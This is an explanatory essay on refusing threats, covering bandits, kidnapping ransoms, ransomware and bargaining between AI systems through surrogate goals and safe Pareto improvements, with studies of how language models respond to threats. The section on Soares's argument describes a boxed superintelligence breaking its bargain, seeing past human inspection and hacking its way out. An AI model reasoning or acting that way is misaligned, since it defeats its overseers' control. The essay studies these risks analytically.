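One commenter replied that refusing threats and deterring aggression don't conflict, because both keep the other side from expecting to gain more than its fair share by threatening or attacking. This argument depends on both sides agreeing about who was entitled to West Berlin, and they did not. Each could have described its own commitment as a defence of its fair share and the other's as blackmail. Another commenter joked that "to make threats" is an irregular verb, conjugated "I deter, you escalate, they blackmail."

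The same commenter described a silk merchant who meets a series of highwaymen, each of whom offers to split the silk equally and threatens to burn it all if he refuses. After five splits, the merchant has about 3% of his silk left. Someone answered that he should let the first highwayman burn all of it, even if the demand is for only 1%. But a highwayman with influence over the other gangs might offer safe passage for a share of the silk. The merchant would then be buying a service, and would have to estimate how likely the other gangs were to attack him and how much this man could do to prevent it.

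### Bandits and farmers

In a harder case, also from the LessWrong discussion about dath ilani and threats, bandits tell some farmers to hand over half their wheat or die. One reader answered that if the bandits can get what they want by killing the farmers, an attack is their disagreement point, so their demand isn't a threat in the story's sense and dath ilani farmers would hand over the wheat.

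Suppose the village has 100 sacks of wheat. A raid would bring the bandits 80, because some would burn. A strong band would suffer losses worth 50 sacks in the fighting, so it would gain 30 by raiding. A weak band would suffer losses worth 100, so it would end up 20 worse off. A raid by either would do the farmers damage worth 300 sacks. Both bands demand 50 sacks in the same words, but the strong band is giving a warning and the weak band is making a threat.

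Another participant objected that this greatly weakens "don't give in to threats". Every band has a reason to seem glad to fight, so the farmers have to estimate how likely this one is to be bluffing. If they consider only this visit, and a weak band would leave when refused, they should pay whenever the chance that the band is strong is more than one in six.

The farmers' policy also affects which bands come. Suppose one strong band arrives every ten years whatever the farmers do, while weak bands come only to villages that pay. If the farmers always refuse, they lose 300 sacks a decade. If they always pay, they give up 50 sacks to the strong band and 50 to each weak one, so refusing is better if paying would attract more than five weak bands a decade. The farmers will struggle to learn this number, because they never find out whether a band they paid was bluffing.

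Even the strong band, which demands 50 sacks, would gain only 30 by raiding, so it should prefer a gift of 31 to a fight. If it would fight rather than accept 31, its demand for the other 19 is a threat. Farmers who knew its strength could offer 31 and refuse the rest, but they would have to guess how many men the band expected to lose. They would also need some assurance that the band wouldn't take the 31 sacks and then raid them.

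The farmers would do better to change the bandits' payoffs. A wall that added 40 to any attacker's losses would leave the strong band 10 worse off after a raid. No band would then prefer fighting to leaving, and the farmers could refuse them all without judging anyone's sincerity.

### Muggers, taxes and a ten-sided die

FDT's case for refusal depends on a threatener who predicts the target accurately, and people seldom face one. They have no way to show strangers their policies, and the strangers who threaten them are poor judges of character. A mugger who picks a woman because she looks well off and is walking alone would have stopped her whatever her policy was, so refusing would only get her hurt. She may also be wrong about what she would do, since many people who intend to refuse would hand over the wallet when they saw the knife.

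Taxes are a different case, because the demand is predictable and everyone knows the penalty for refusing. By the story's test, prison for unpaid taxes is largely a threat, as crucifixion is in Golarion. But a tax office sends its demands to everyone, however likely they are to refuse, so one person who refuses goes to prison and changes nothing. The reader who considered the rule an aspiration assumed that Thellim, a dath ilani who ends up on Earth in another story, pays her taxes once she has settled in. A Chelish pupil is in much the same position as a taxpayer, because her teacher whips everyone who does badly.

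The reader who recalled the five-dollar aliens noted that people in power make worse demands all the time, and that humanity wouldn't survive if everybody responded with mutual destruction. The reader concluded that individuals can't realistically avoid giving in, but that institutions can commit publicly to refusing. Governments can announce that they don't negotiate with terrorists. Companies can all refuse to pay computer extortionists, which costs more at first, in the hope that it will eventually cost less.

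The risk analyst in *Probabilistic Negotiation*, who let a ten-sided die decide whether he stayed in his job, announced his policy in advance. He kept the roll private because the company would have learned from a low number that he was leaving, long before he had found another job. He offered to fix the random number in advance in a form that his boss could check later, but the company didn't think this necessary. His boss therefore knew the policy but had to trust him to follow it.

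The policy may not have put much pressure on the company either. The analyst had recently been promoted and didn't think he was likely to leave. He pointed out to his managers that a 90% chance of staying was better than the industry's usual rate. This may have sounded to them more like reassurance than a penalty for an average rating.

One commenter pointed out that a boss could also reply that he had settled the rating before he heard about the probabilities. The employee would then have to either risk his job for no benefit or abandon the policy he had announced. The outcome is little evidence of whether the method worked, since nobody knows what rating the employee would have got without it.

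### Does refusing ransom prevent kidnapping?

Ransom is a better test of the rule than muggings because a government can publish a policy and keep to it for decades. The United States has officially refused concessions to terrorist kidnappers since 1973, when the Palestinian group Black September seized two American diplomats in Khartoum. President Nixon said publicly that the government would not give in to blackmail, and the kidnappers killed both men hours after hearing it.

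In *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the American research organization RAND, Jenkins (2018) argues that the no-concessions policy may fail to deter kidnappers because they don't know about it, don't believe it or don't care. A terrorism database at the University of Maryland lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016. Remote tribal groups or individuals, some of them mentally ill, carried out 18 of these kidnappings and probably didn't know about the policy. Unknown perpetrators carried out another 118, and most seem to have been criminals who would take money from a family or a company as readily as from a government.

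Kidnappers also had reasons to doubt that Washington would refuse concessions. In the 1980s, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran in return for help freeing hostages in Lebanon. Other governments have released prisoners to free Americans, and the United States doesn't stop private citizens from paying. Some kidnappers want publicity or a shield against bombing, which they get whatever Washington decides.

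The best statistical case for refusal is Brandt, George and Sandler's *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers* (2016). They estimated how kidnappers' past success in winning concessions affected later kidnappings, using a model that lets the rate of kidnapping shift at dates not fixed in advance. They compared three groups: the United States and Britain, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries with a reputation for paying. Depending on the group, successful negotiations encouraged between 64% and 87% more kidnappings from 2001 to 2013, and between 26% and 57% more from 1978 to 2013.

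The groups differ less than their official policies suggest. Jenkins reports that kidnappers won concessions in about 11% of American cases and 10% of British ones between 2001 and 2013, compared with 24% in the ten countries that supposedly pay. Eight of those ten are also in the European Union, so the second and third groups overlap heavily.

Jenkins contrasts these results with two studies that reached a different conclusion. Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton, in a 2015 report for the military academy at West Point, found little sign that jihadist groups choose victims by nationality, and thought that kidnappers mostly take whoever is in the wrong place. Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman, in a 2017 study of 1,185 Western hostages for the think tank New America, found no clear link between a country's policy and the number of its citizens taken.

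A government's refusal to pay seems to matter more after a kidnapping than before it. According to Loertscher and Milton, jihadist captors killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of those from other Western countries. New America's researchers found that jihadist groups freed eight in ten hostages from the European Union, but one in four Americans. Jenkins thinks hostility to the United States explains part of the difference. But if kidnappers learn a captive's nationality only after taking him, his government's policy can't have protected him from capture, but may still get him killed.

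By a rough calculation, refusing concessions saves hostages' lives overall only if concessions would almost quadruple kidnappings. Suppose 100 people are kidnapped under a policy of refusal and captors kill 47 of them. If concessions raised the number of kidnappings by 64% to 87% but captors killed only 12% of the hostages, 20 to 22 of the 164 to 187 hostages would die. The comparison combines studies with different samples and attributes all the extra American deaths to the policy. It also leaves out the additional people held captive and the weapons that ransoms buy, which are now the American government's main reason for refusing to pay.

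Jenkins finds the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping stronger than the evidence that refusal deters it. After Brazil freed 15 prisoners in 1969 in exchange for the American ambassador, guerrillas seized more diplomats, and the ransom rose to 40 prisoners and then to 70. But kidnappings continued in Uruguay, which refused to bargain. When the Argentine government took a hard line, guerrillas began kidnapping company executives instead, and their demands grew from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Jenkins thinks kidnappings fall mainly when the authorities catch the kidnappers and destroy their organizations. This changes the kidnappers' payoffs directly, as the farmers' wall changes the bandits'.

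### Ransomware

Ransomware gangs break into a computer network, lock its files and demand money for the key. Most now also steal data and threaten to publish it. A gang loses almost nothing by publishing, so even under dath ilan's more lenient rule of probabilistic acceptance, a victim should practically always refuse.

Victims increasingly refuse to pay. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) reports that the share of the firm's clients who paid reached a record low in the second quarter of 2026. A Coveware specialist put the share at 19% in ASCII.jp's interview *「身代金を払えば復元できる」は過去の幻想* (2026). When the gang had only stolen data, 15% paid. These clients had all hired a firm that handles extortion cases, so they may not be typical.

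DCOD's *Ransomware : moins de 10 % des victimes paient la rançon* (2026) puts the share of victims who paid even lower, at just under 9% for the first eight months of 2026. This is probably too low, because it covers only victims whose decision became public, and organizations that refuse have less to be embarrassed about than those that pay.

Claimed attacks nevertheless rose by 50% in 2025, while the share of victims who paid fell to 28%, according to figures from the research company Chainalysis reported in The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Chainalysis traced about $820 million in payments for 2025, compared with $892 million for 2024. But its first estimate for 2024 was only $813 million, and it expects the 2025 figure to reach about $900 million as it identifies more payments. The gangs' total income therefore hardly changed,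 although they earned about a third less per claimed attack.

The rise continued in 2026. Help Net Security's *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (2026) reports that gangs listed 2,830 victims on their websites in the third quarter, the most on record, and that the number of active gangs rose from 91 to 117 in three months. Infosecurity Magazine's *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (2026) reports another count of 2,627 claimed attacks, 61% more than a year earlier, though victims had confirmed only 247. Gangs mostly list victims who haven't paid, so the lists grow when more victims refuse, even if attacks don't increase. But this effect is small, since a fall from 28% to 19% in the share who pay would lengthen the lists by only an eighth.

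Victims probably don't refuse often enough to make attacks unprofitable. The median payment among Coveware's clients in the second quarter was $150,000. A gang that collected this from 19% of its victims would average $28,500 per attack. If each attack cost $5,000, an invented figure, the gang would lose money only if fewer than one victim in thirty paid. Gangs also tend to attack whoever has weak security, without finding out who is likely to pay, so a company gains little protection by being known to refuse.

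Most refusals also don't show that companies have adopted Keltham's rule. Many companies can now restore their files from protected backups, so they lose less by refusing. Paying has also become a worse bargain. When police broke up the gang LockBit in 2024, they found that it had kept data it had promised to delete. The specialist told ASCII.jp that one victim paid eight times. A company that followed causal decision theory and had no interest in deterring anyone would also refuse in these circumstances.

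Those who refuse still bear the whole loss, while any deterrence benefits everyone. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the state of Berlin publicly rejected a demand for $2.3 million, and the gang published 5.7 terabytes of the state's data, including citizens' personal information. The next city will benefit only if gangs notice such refusals and give up on cities. A legal ban on paying would make refusal more visible and harder to abandon. North Carolina forbids public bodies from paying, and the British government has proposed a similar ban. If gangs respond as the Argentine kidnappers did, they will turn to private companies, which could still pay.

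## What would the rule mean for bargaining between AI systems?

AI systems may know far more about one another than ransomware gangs know about their victims, which would bring them closer to the ideal agents the rule describes.

### Copies, code and commitments

Anyone with a copy of an AI system can threaten it a thousand times and count how often it gives in. In the Mechanical Blackmail problem, refusing costs less than paying only if the blackmailer predicts her targets' responses with more than 99.9% accuracy. Human blackmailers are not that accurate, but one who could run a copy of her target might be. Two copies of a system run the same function in the plainest sense, so functional decision theory (FDT) applies to them without any argument about what counts as the same calculation.

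Programs that can read each other's code can also make deals that people can't, such as each committing to cooperate only with programs that have made the same commitment. In April 2026, DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* set out the Center on Long-Term Risk's plans for studying such commitments. He suggests that a system might also hand a negotiation to a subordinate agent whose instructions the other side can audit.

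These advantages are smaller for today's systems. A language model is a very long list of numbers, and nobody can tell from the list how the model will behave in a situation that hasn't been tried. A threatener with a copy of the model could also test ten thousand wordings of her threat and send the one that works. If the copy draws its random numbers in the same way as the original, she could predict the die roll that probabilistic acceptance depends on, so her target would need a source of randomness that its copies don't share.

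Binding commitments can also lead to a commitment race. In DiGiovanni's example, two AI systems each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource before either can verify what the other has done.

### Will capable agents threaten each other?

The LessWrong post that extended probabilistic acceptance to threats in 2024 was mostly about AI systems and aliens. Its author expects them to coordinate and rarely race to commit. If capable agents use probabilistic acceptance, others will see that threatening them isn't worthwhile, so the agents will rarely have to choose at random whether to give in. The author also expects training to produce agents like this, because it reinforces whatever decision methods get good results.

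The claim about training is doubtful. Training strengthens whatever succeeds on the training problems. If nobody during training predicts what the system will do and acts on the prediction, the system gains nothing by refusing threats. It may not correct this later, either. DiGiovanni cites work by Cooper and colleagues for the view that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting.

The Center on Long-Term Risk works on the worst outcomes that advanced AI might bring, especially s-risks (risks of suffering on an enormous scale). Its researchers doubt that a policy of refusal is enough, because a threatener can ignore it just as her target ignores her commitment. One of them, replying to the 2024 post, was not convinced that capable agents would solve this problem so reliably that people could neglect preventing harmful threats by or against the AI systems they deploy.

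The two sides disagree more about what to do now than about what will usually happen. DiGiovanni himself expects capable systems to find ways to make conflict less destructive, but he doesn't think this is overwhelmingly likely. Early systems, or the people in charge of them, might make crude commitments that rule those ways out. If a threat could destroy a civilization, even a 1% chance of somebody carrying it out would justify a lot of work to prevent it, and showing that capable agents will seldom threaten each other doesn't show that the chance is lower than that.

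### Surrogate goals

Refusing makes threats less common but does not limit the damage when somebody carries one out. A surrogate goal is meant to limit that damage by giving the threatener something harmless to threaten instead. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named it in a 2017 blog post. Yudkowsky independently considered a similar idea.

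*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) illustrates surrogate goals with a business owner, Bob, who lets an AI agent make decisions for him. A rival, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. Bob could have given his agent the extra goal beforehand of preventing Alice from burning $100 of her own money. The agent must care about this exactly as much as it cares about preventing $100 worth of hostile advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same to carry out and works equally often, but if the agent refuses and she burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

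Suppose Bob would lose $300 by leaving the market and $1,000 from the advertisements, Alice would gain $200 if he left, and Bob's agent gives in 40% of the time. These figures are invented, unlike Alice's $100.

| | Alice threatens to advertise | Alice threatens to burn money |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's average | 0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 100 = 20 | 0.4 × 200 − 0.6 × 100 = 20 |
| Bob's average | −0.4 × 300 − 0.6 × 1,000 = −720 | −0.4 × 300 = −120 |

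Alice does equally well either way, so she has no reason to object or to switch. Bob can give her a reason to switch by making his agent care slightly more about the burning than about the advertisements.

The surrogate goal doesn't stop Alice from threatening Bob, since she still gains 20 on average. To stop her, his agent would have to give in less than one time in three. If it gives in 30% of the time and Alice threatens Bob anyway, Bob loses 90 on average with the surrogate goal, compared with 790 without it. A surrogate goal can therefore make dath ilan's rule much safer to follow.

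Anyone who can commit an agent to a surrogate goal could presumably commit it to refusing every threat instead. Oesterheld and colleagues see an advantage in the surrogate goal because it leaves Alice as well off as before, while a policy of refusal would leave her worse off. With the surrogate goal, she has no reason to rush to commit herself before Bob adopts it. Bob also doesn't have to estimate how likely she is to threaten him, as he would if he offered her a fixed sum not to.

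### Safe Pareto improvements

A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. Oesterheld and the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer introduced the term "safe Pareto improvement" in 2022 for a change that is a Pareto improvement however the parties would otherwise have behaved. Surrogate goals are one example. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) describes a mutual friend who must choose which of two games Alice and Bob will play. The friend can't predict how they will play either game, but may still be able to tell that one game is better for both people.

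This matters in a game such as Chicken, where Alice and Bob might each expect the other to swerve. Neither would then agree to toss a coin, because each expects to do better without it. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) considers a version in which Bob can also concede. Conceding is always worse for him than swerving, so he would never choose it for his own sake. The table gives Alice's result first.

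| | Bob goes straight | Bob swerves | Bob concedes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice goes straight | −9, −9 | 5, 1 | 8, 0 |
| Alice swerves | 1, 5 | 3, 3 | 8, 0 |

They could agree to play on paper instead. Each secretly writes "straight" or "swerve", they reveal what they wrote, and a binding agreement settles what they do and who pays whom.

| Alice writes | Bob writes | What the agreement requires | Result |
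|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | Swerve | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 3 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve | Straight | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve | Swerve | Bob concedes and Alice pays him 4 | 4, 4 |
| Straight | Straight | They crash with probability 5/12, and otherwise both swerve | −2, −2 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This changes nobody's preferences between gambles, so Alice and Bob have the same reasons to write "straight" as they had to drive straight. If each would have driven straight one time in six, which is the equilibrium when both randomize, each will write "straight" one time in six. Neither ever does worse than before, and both usually do better. The arrangement keeps some risk of a crash because both would write "straight" more often if it were safer than driving straight.

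The argument assumes that people play two games the same way if the games have the same structure. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states this as a formal assumption. It would fail if drivers took a contest on paper less seriously than one on the road.

In ordinary Chicken, Bob can't concede, so every outcome except a crash is worth 6 in total, and payments between the drivers can't improve on all of them. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose bringing in an outside bettor. Alice and Bob promise never to crash, but to pay the bettor 24 if both write "straight", which is as much as they would have lost in the crash. The bettor pays for this promise in advance. If she expects each of them to write "straight" one time in six, she should value it at 24/36, or 2/3. Alice and Bob share that sum, keep the incentives they had before, and avoid the crash.

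*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes programs that can renegotiate. If two such programs' original strategies would lead to a wasteful conflict, both propose something less destructive. Otherwise, each follows its original strategy. DiGiovanni gives the example of two AI systems, here called Fair and Hawk, bargaining over the values of a successor. Fair demands a 50% share, while Hawk demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if Fair refuses. Their renegotiating versions make the same demands, but when these clash, both propose fighting for control without the device. They could also agree to honour the result of a simulated war.

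Fair and Hawk might be able to avoid fighting. According to DiGiovanni, he and his colleagues found conditions under which each side can do at least as well as if it had conceded everything the other demanded. Here that would guarantee Fair 20% and Hawk 50%, and the remaining 30% might go to neither. Losing that 30% discourages greed, because Hawk would have less reason to moderate its demand if it could expect more than 50% after a clash. Yudkowsky's 2013 list of fallback bargains has a similar purpose.

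### When would these methods fail?

Alice won't threaten to burn money unless she believes that Bob's agent cares whether she does. If she can't verify this, or has never heard of surrogate goals, she will threaten to run the advertisements as before. If Bob tried to steer her towards burning money by making his agent less willing to give in to threats of advertising, the agent would refuse her more often, and Bob would suffer the full damage from the advertisements.

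Making conflict less harmful can also make people more aggressive. Suppose Bob notices that burning money can't hurt him and tells his agent to give in to the threat of it only 10% of the time. Alice would then lose 70 on average by making that threat, and if the agent still gave in to the advertising threat 40% of the time, she would go back to that one. The surrogate goal therefore protects Bob only if he doesn't use it to resist threats more often.

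DiGiovanni expects AI systems to insist on some assurance that their counterparts won't take advantage of such a scheme, but it is unclear what the assurance should be. A system might demand 60% whether or not the other side takes part, which seems fair. But if it would have demanded only 50% had it known beforehand that the other side would stay out, the scheme has raised its demand. Timing may matter for the same reason. An agent that already has a surrogate goal will be careful about what it demands, because it could lose from surrogate threats. Bob has no such reason for care if he fixes the demands before adding the goal.

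The parties must also agree on which improvement to adopt, since several may be available. If each party insists on its own favourite, they have to bargain again. Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random games of each of seven sizes and found that improvements were available much more often when players could pay each other. But payments also tended to make agreement harder, because they let the players move gains from one to the other.

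DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé gave conditions under which agents would all choose the same improvement, but these are demanding. The agents must commit independently, be able to verify how each other's programs would have responded to different programs, and not expect those who stay out of the scheme to bargain harder against those who join. DiGiovanni reports unpublished work suggesting that the main argument may still hold when one side commits first, though he has not yet checked it carefully.

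Developers could also rule these methods out by accident. They might sensibly forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. If a war between AI systems then killed everyone who could give approval, the surviving system could never adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni thinks developers could make an exception for this case at little risk, but they would have to be sure that a system couldn't use the exception to change its values in other ways.

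### Would such agents be generous to humans?

Nate Soares, who helped develop FDT, argues that an agent using logical decision theory (LDT), the family that includes FDT, cooperates only when that gets it more of what it wants. If it plays a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" painted on it, it will normally defect, because the rock will cooperate anyway. Soares thinks some people misunderstand this when they hope that a very capable AI system would leave humanity a few stars or galaxies because its decision theory favours cooperation.

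Soares imagines an AI system that wants only paperclips and is locked in a box. Humans offer to release it in exchange for half the universe. Once free, it could keep the bargain or take everything. It has a reason to keep the bargain only if the humans' decision to release it depended on whether it would keep it.

One can work out how strong this dependence must be. Let r be the chance that humans would release a system that keeps its promise, t the chance that they would release one that breaks it, and s the share of the universe they ask for. An honest system gets 1 − s if they release it and a treacherous one gets everything, so honesty pays only if

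t < (1 − s)r.

To get half the universe in exchange for releasing an AI system, humans would have to release honest systems more than twice as often as treacherous ones. If they can't tell the difference, they release both equally often and get nothing. Releasing a system because they think it has a 50% chance of being honest, and would therefore give them a quarter of the universe on average, gives it no reason to be honest.

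The less humans ask for, the easier it is to keep the AI honest. If they asked for 1% of the resources within reach, treachery would leave the AI worse off if it lowered the chance of release by more than 1%. If they asked for a single star system, about 10⁻²⁴ of those resources, an extremely slight ability to detect treachery would be enough. Soares still expects humans to fail, because a superintelligence could see how they had inspected it and become almost certain that they had looked in the wrong place. In practice, he expects it to hack its way out of the box. He also argues that anyone who understood such a system well enough to trade with it could probably build a friendly one instead.

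Threats wouldn't help humans either. They might vow that, if they survived by luck, they would run many copies of the AI system and make every copy fail at its goal unless the original had shared the universe. This is roughly Roko's basilisk with the roles reversed. An LDT agent would have the same reason to ignore it, so the rule that protects dath ilani from robbers would also protect the system from this threat.

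Soares's argument seems right about decision theory, but it shows only that LDT gives such a system no reason to be generous, and the system's values might still give it one. The best reply is that training, especially among many agents with social problems to solve, could leave a system with some respect for what others want. Even a little might be enough, since a star system would be so small a part of what it had. Soares considers this a false hope because he thinks putting kindness into an AI system is about as hard as the whole problem of giving it good values. Decision theory can't settle this disagreement, which is about what training does.

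Soares allows that the system might keep scans of human brains to sell to aliens who cared about us. Humanity would then owe its survival to the aliens' kindness. Humans also have more to offer now than they would in his example, because AI systems still depend on them for electricity and chips. But an AI system's promise to reciprocate later is worth little unless humans can tell whether the system will keep it.

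### How do language models bargain?

Language models learn much of their bargaining from human writing, and their developers then train them to be helpful, so they may behave very differently from ideal agents. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, January 2026) reports how six models, most of them small, played the ultimatum game. The researchers asked each model how much it would offer and, separately, the lowest share it would accept. The questions were hypothetical, with stakes from $10 to $10,000. The model either played for itself or advised a person, and the other player was either a person or an AI. The researchers repeated each combination about 50 times or more, in a fresh conversation each time.

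| Model | Average offer | Average lowest share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.2% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | 33.1% | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44.1% | 10.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 62.3% | 46.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67.9% | 36.3% |

GPT-5 mini comes closest to CDT's prediction in both roles, so it is easy to exploit. A proposer who knew the lowest offer it would accept could keep more than 99% of the money. It may also be a poor adviser. When it advised one person on dividing $10 with another, it recommended offering about 3.5% on average. People seldom accept offers that low, so someone who followed this advice would probably earn much less than by offering an equal split.

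Mistral's limit is closest to a dath ilani child's, but the model offered well over half, which no dath ilani would think fair. Offers also varied widely around the averages. The larger Llama model offered another AI about 92% of $10 when it played for itself, but only about 20% when it advised a person. Four of the six models became less generous as the stakes rose.

Models often gave avoiding rejection as the reason for a generous offer. Some wrongly described the game as zero-sum, although both players lose when the responder refuses. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that training models to be helpful made them generous, but they didn't test versions without that training.

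The experiment can't show whether any model follows dath ilan's rule. Each model had to give a single lowest share it would accept, so a model that would accept $4 out of $10 five times in six had no way to report that. Nobody told the models that the proposer had predicted their answers, so the results also give little evidence about whether they reason according to FDT.

### How do they respond to threats?

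Oesterheld and colleagues tested surrogate goals by presenting language models with threats. They published the results in April 2026, but the models date from 2023 and 2024 and include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. They used GPT-4 to write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company says it will spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner pays to appear in its directory. Each scenario also had a version in which the threatener would burn the same amount of money, and one with a pointless threat, such as spending $100 baking pineapple pizzas.

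In early trials, some models seemed never to give in, as Keltham would advise. But even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to bake nine very salty loaves, as readily as to ordinary ones, which suggests that they were not weighing the harm. A plausible explanation from Oesterheld and colleagues is that, in the texts models learn from, somebody who makes such a threat usually has a reason to think the listener would mind.

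Neither habit was useful for testing surrogate goals, so the researchers rewrote their instructions to get more varied answers and to discourage models from giving in to pointless threats. The rates they measured afterwards are therefore poor evidence of how often models give in without such instructions.

Explaining surrogate goals in the prompt did not reliably make models treat threats to burn money like ordinary threats. Training GPT-3.5 on examples worked much better, as did a two-step procedure. The model first checks whether a scenario contains a surrogate threat and, if so, rewrites it as the ordinary threat it stands for. It then responds to the rewritten version in a new conversation, which omits the fact that the original threat was harmless, so that fact can't make the model more likely to refuse.

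The step-by-step procedure also had the fewest side effects. The researchers wrote another 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons unrelated to a threat, such as an art installation. A model that applied the surrogate goal too broadly might waste resources on preventing the burning. The procedure changed models' choices by at most 1 to 5 percentage points, depending on the model, compared with about 9 points for the trained GPT-3.5.

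These experiments test only the target's part in the scheme. Bob's protection also depends on whether Alice, or an AI agent acting for her, notices the surrogate goal, believes it is real and changes her threat. The models could only give in or refuse, whereas a real agent might call the police or answer hostile advertisements with its own. It isn't clear what the equivalent response would be to a threat to burn money.

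Neither Araujo and Uhlig nor Oesterheld and colleagues asked a model to decide whether to threaten somebody. DiGiovanni plans to test whether models make or recommend rash commitments, first in conversations and then in negotiations between AI agents. In April 2026 he described current models as mostly poor at reasoning about safe Pareto improvements, even with a lot of explanation. This was his impression from using them, not a measurement, and he thought they might soon improve quickly.
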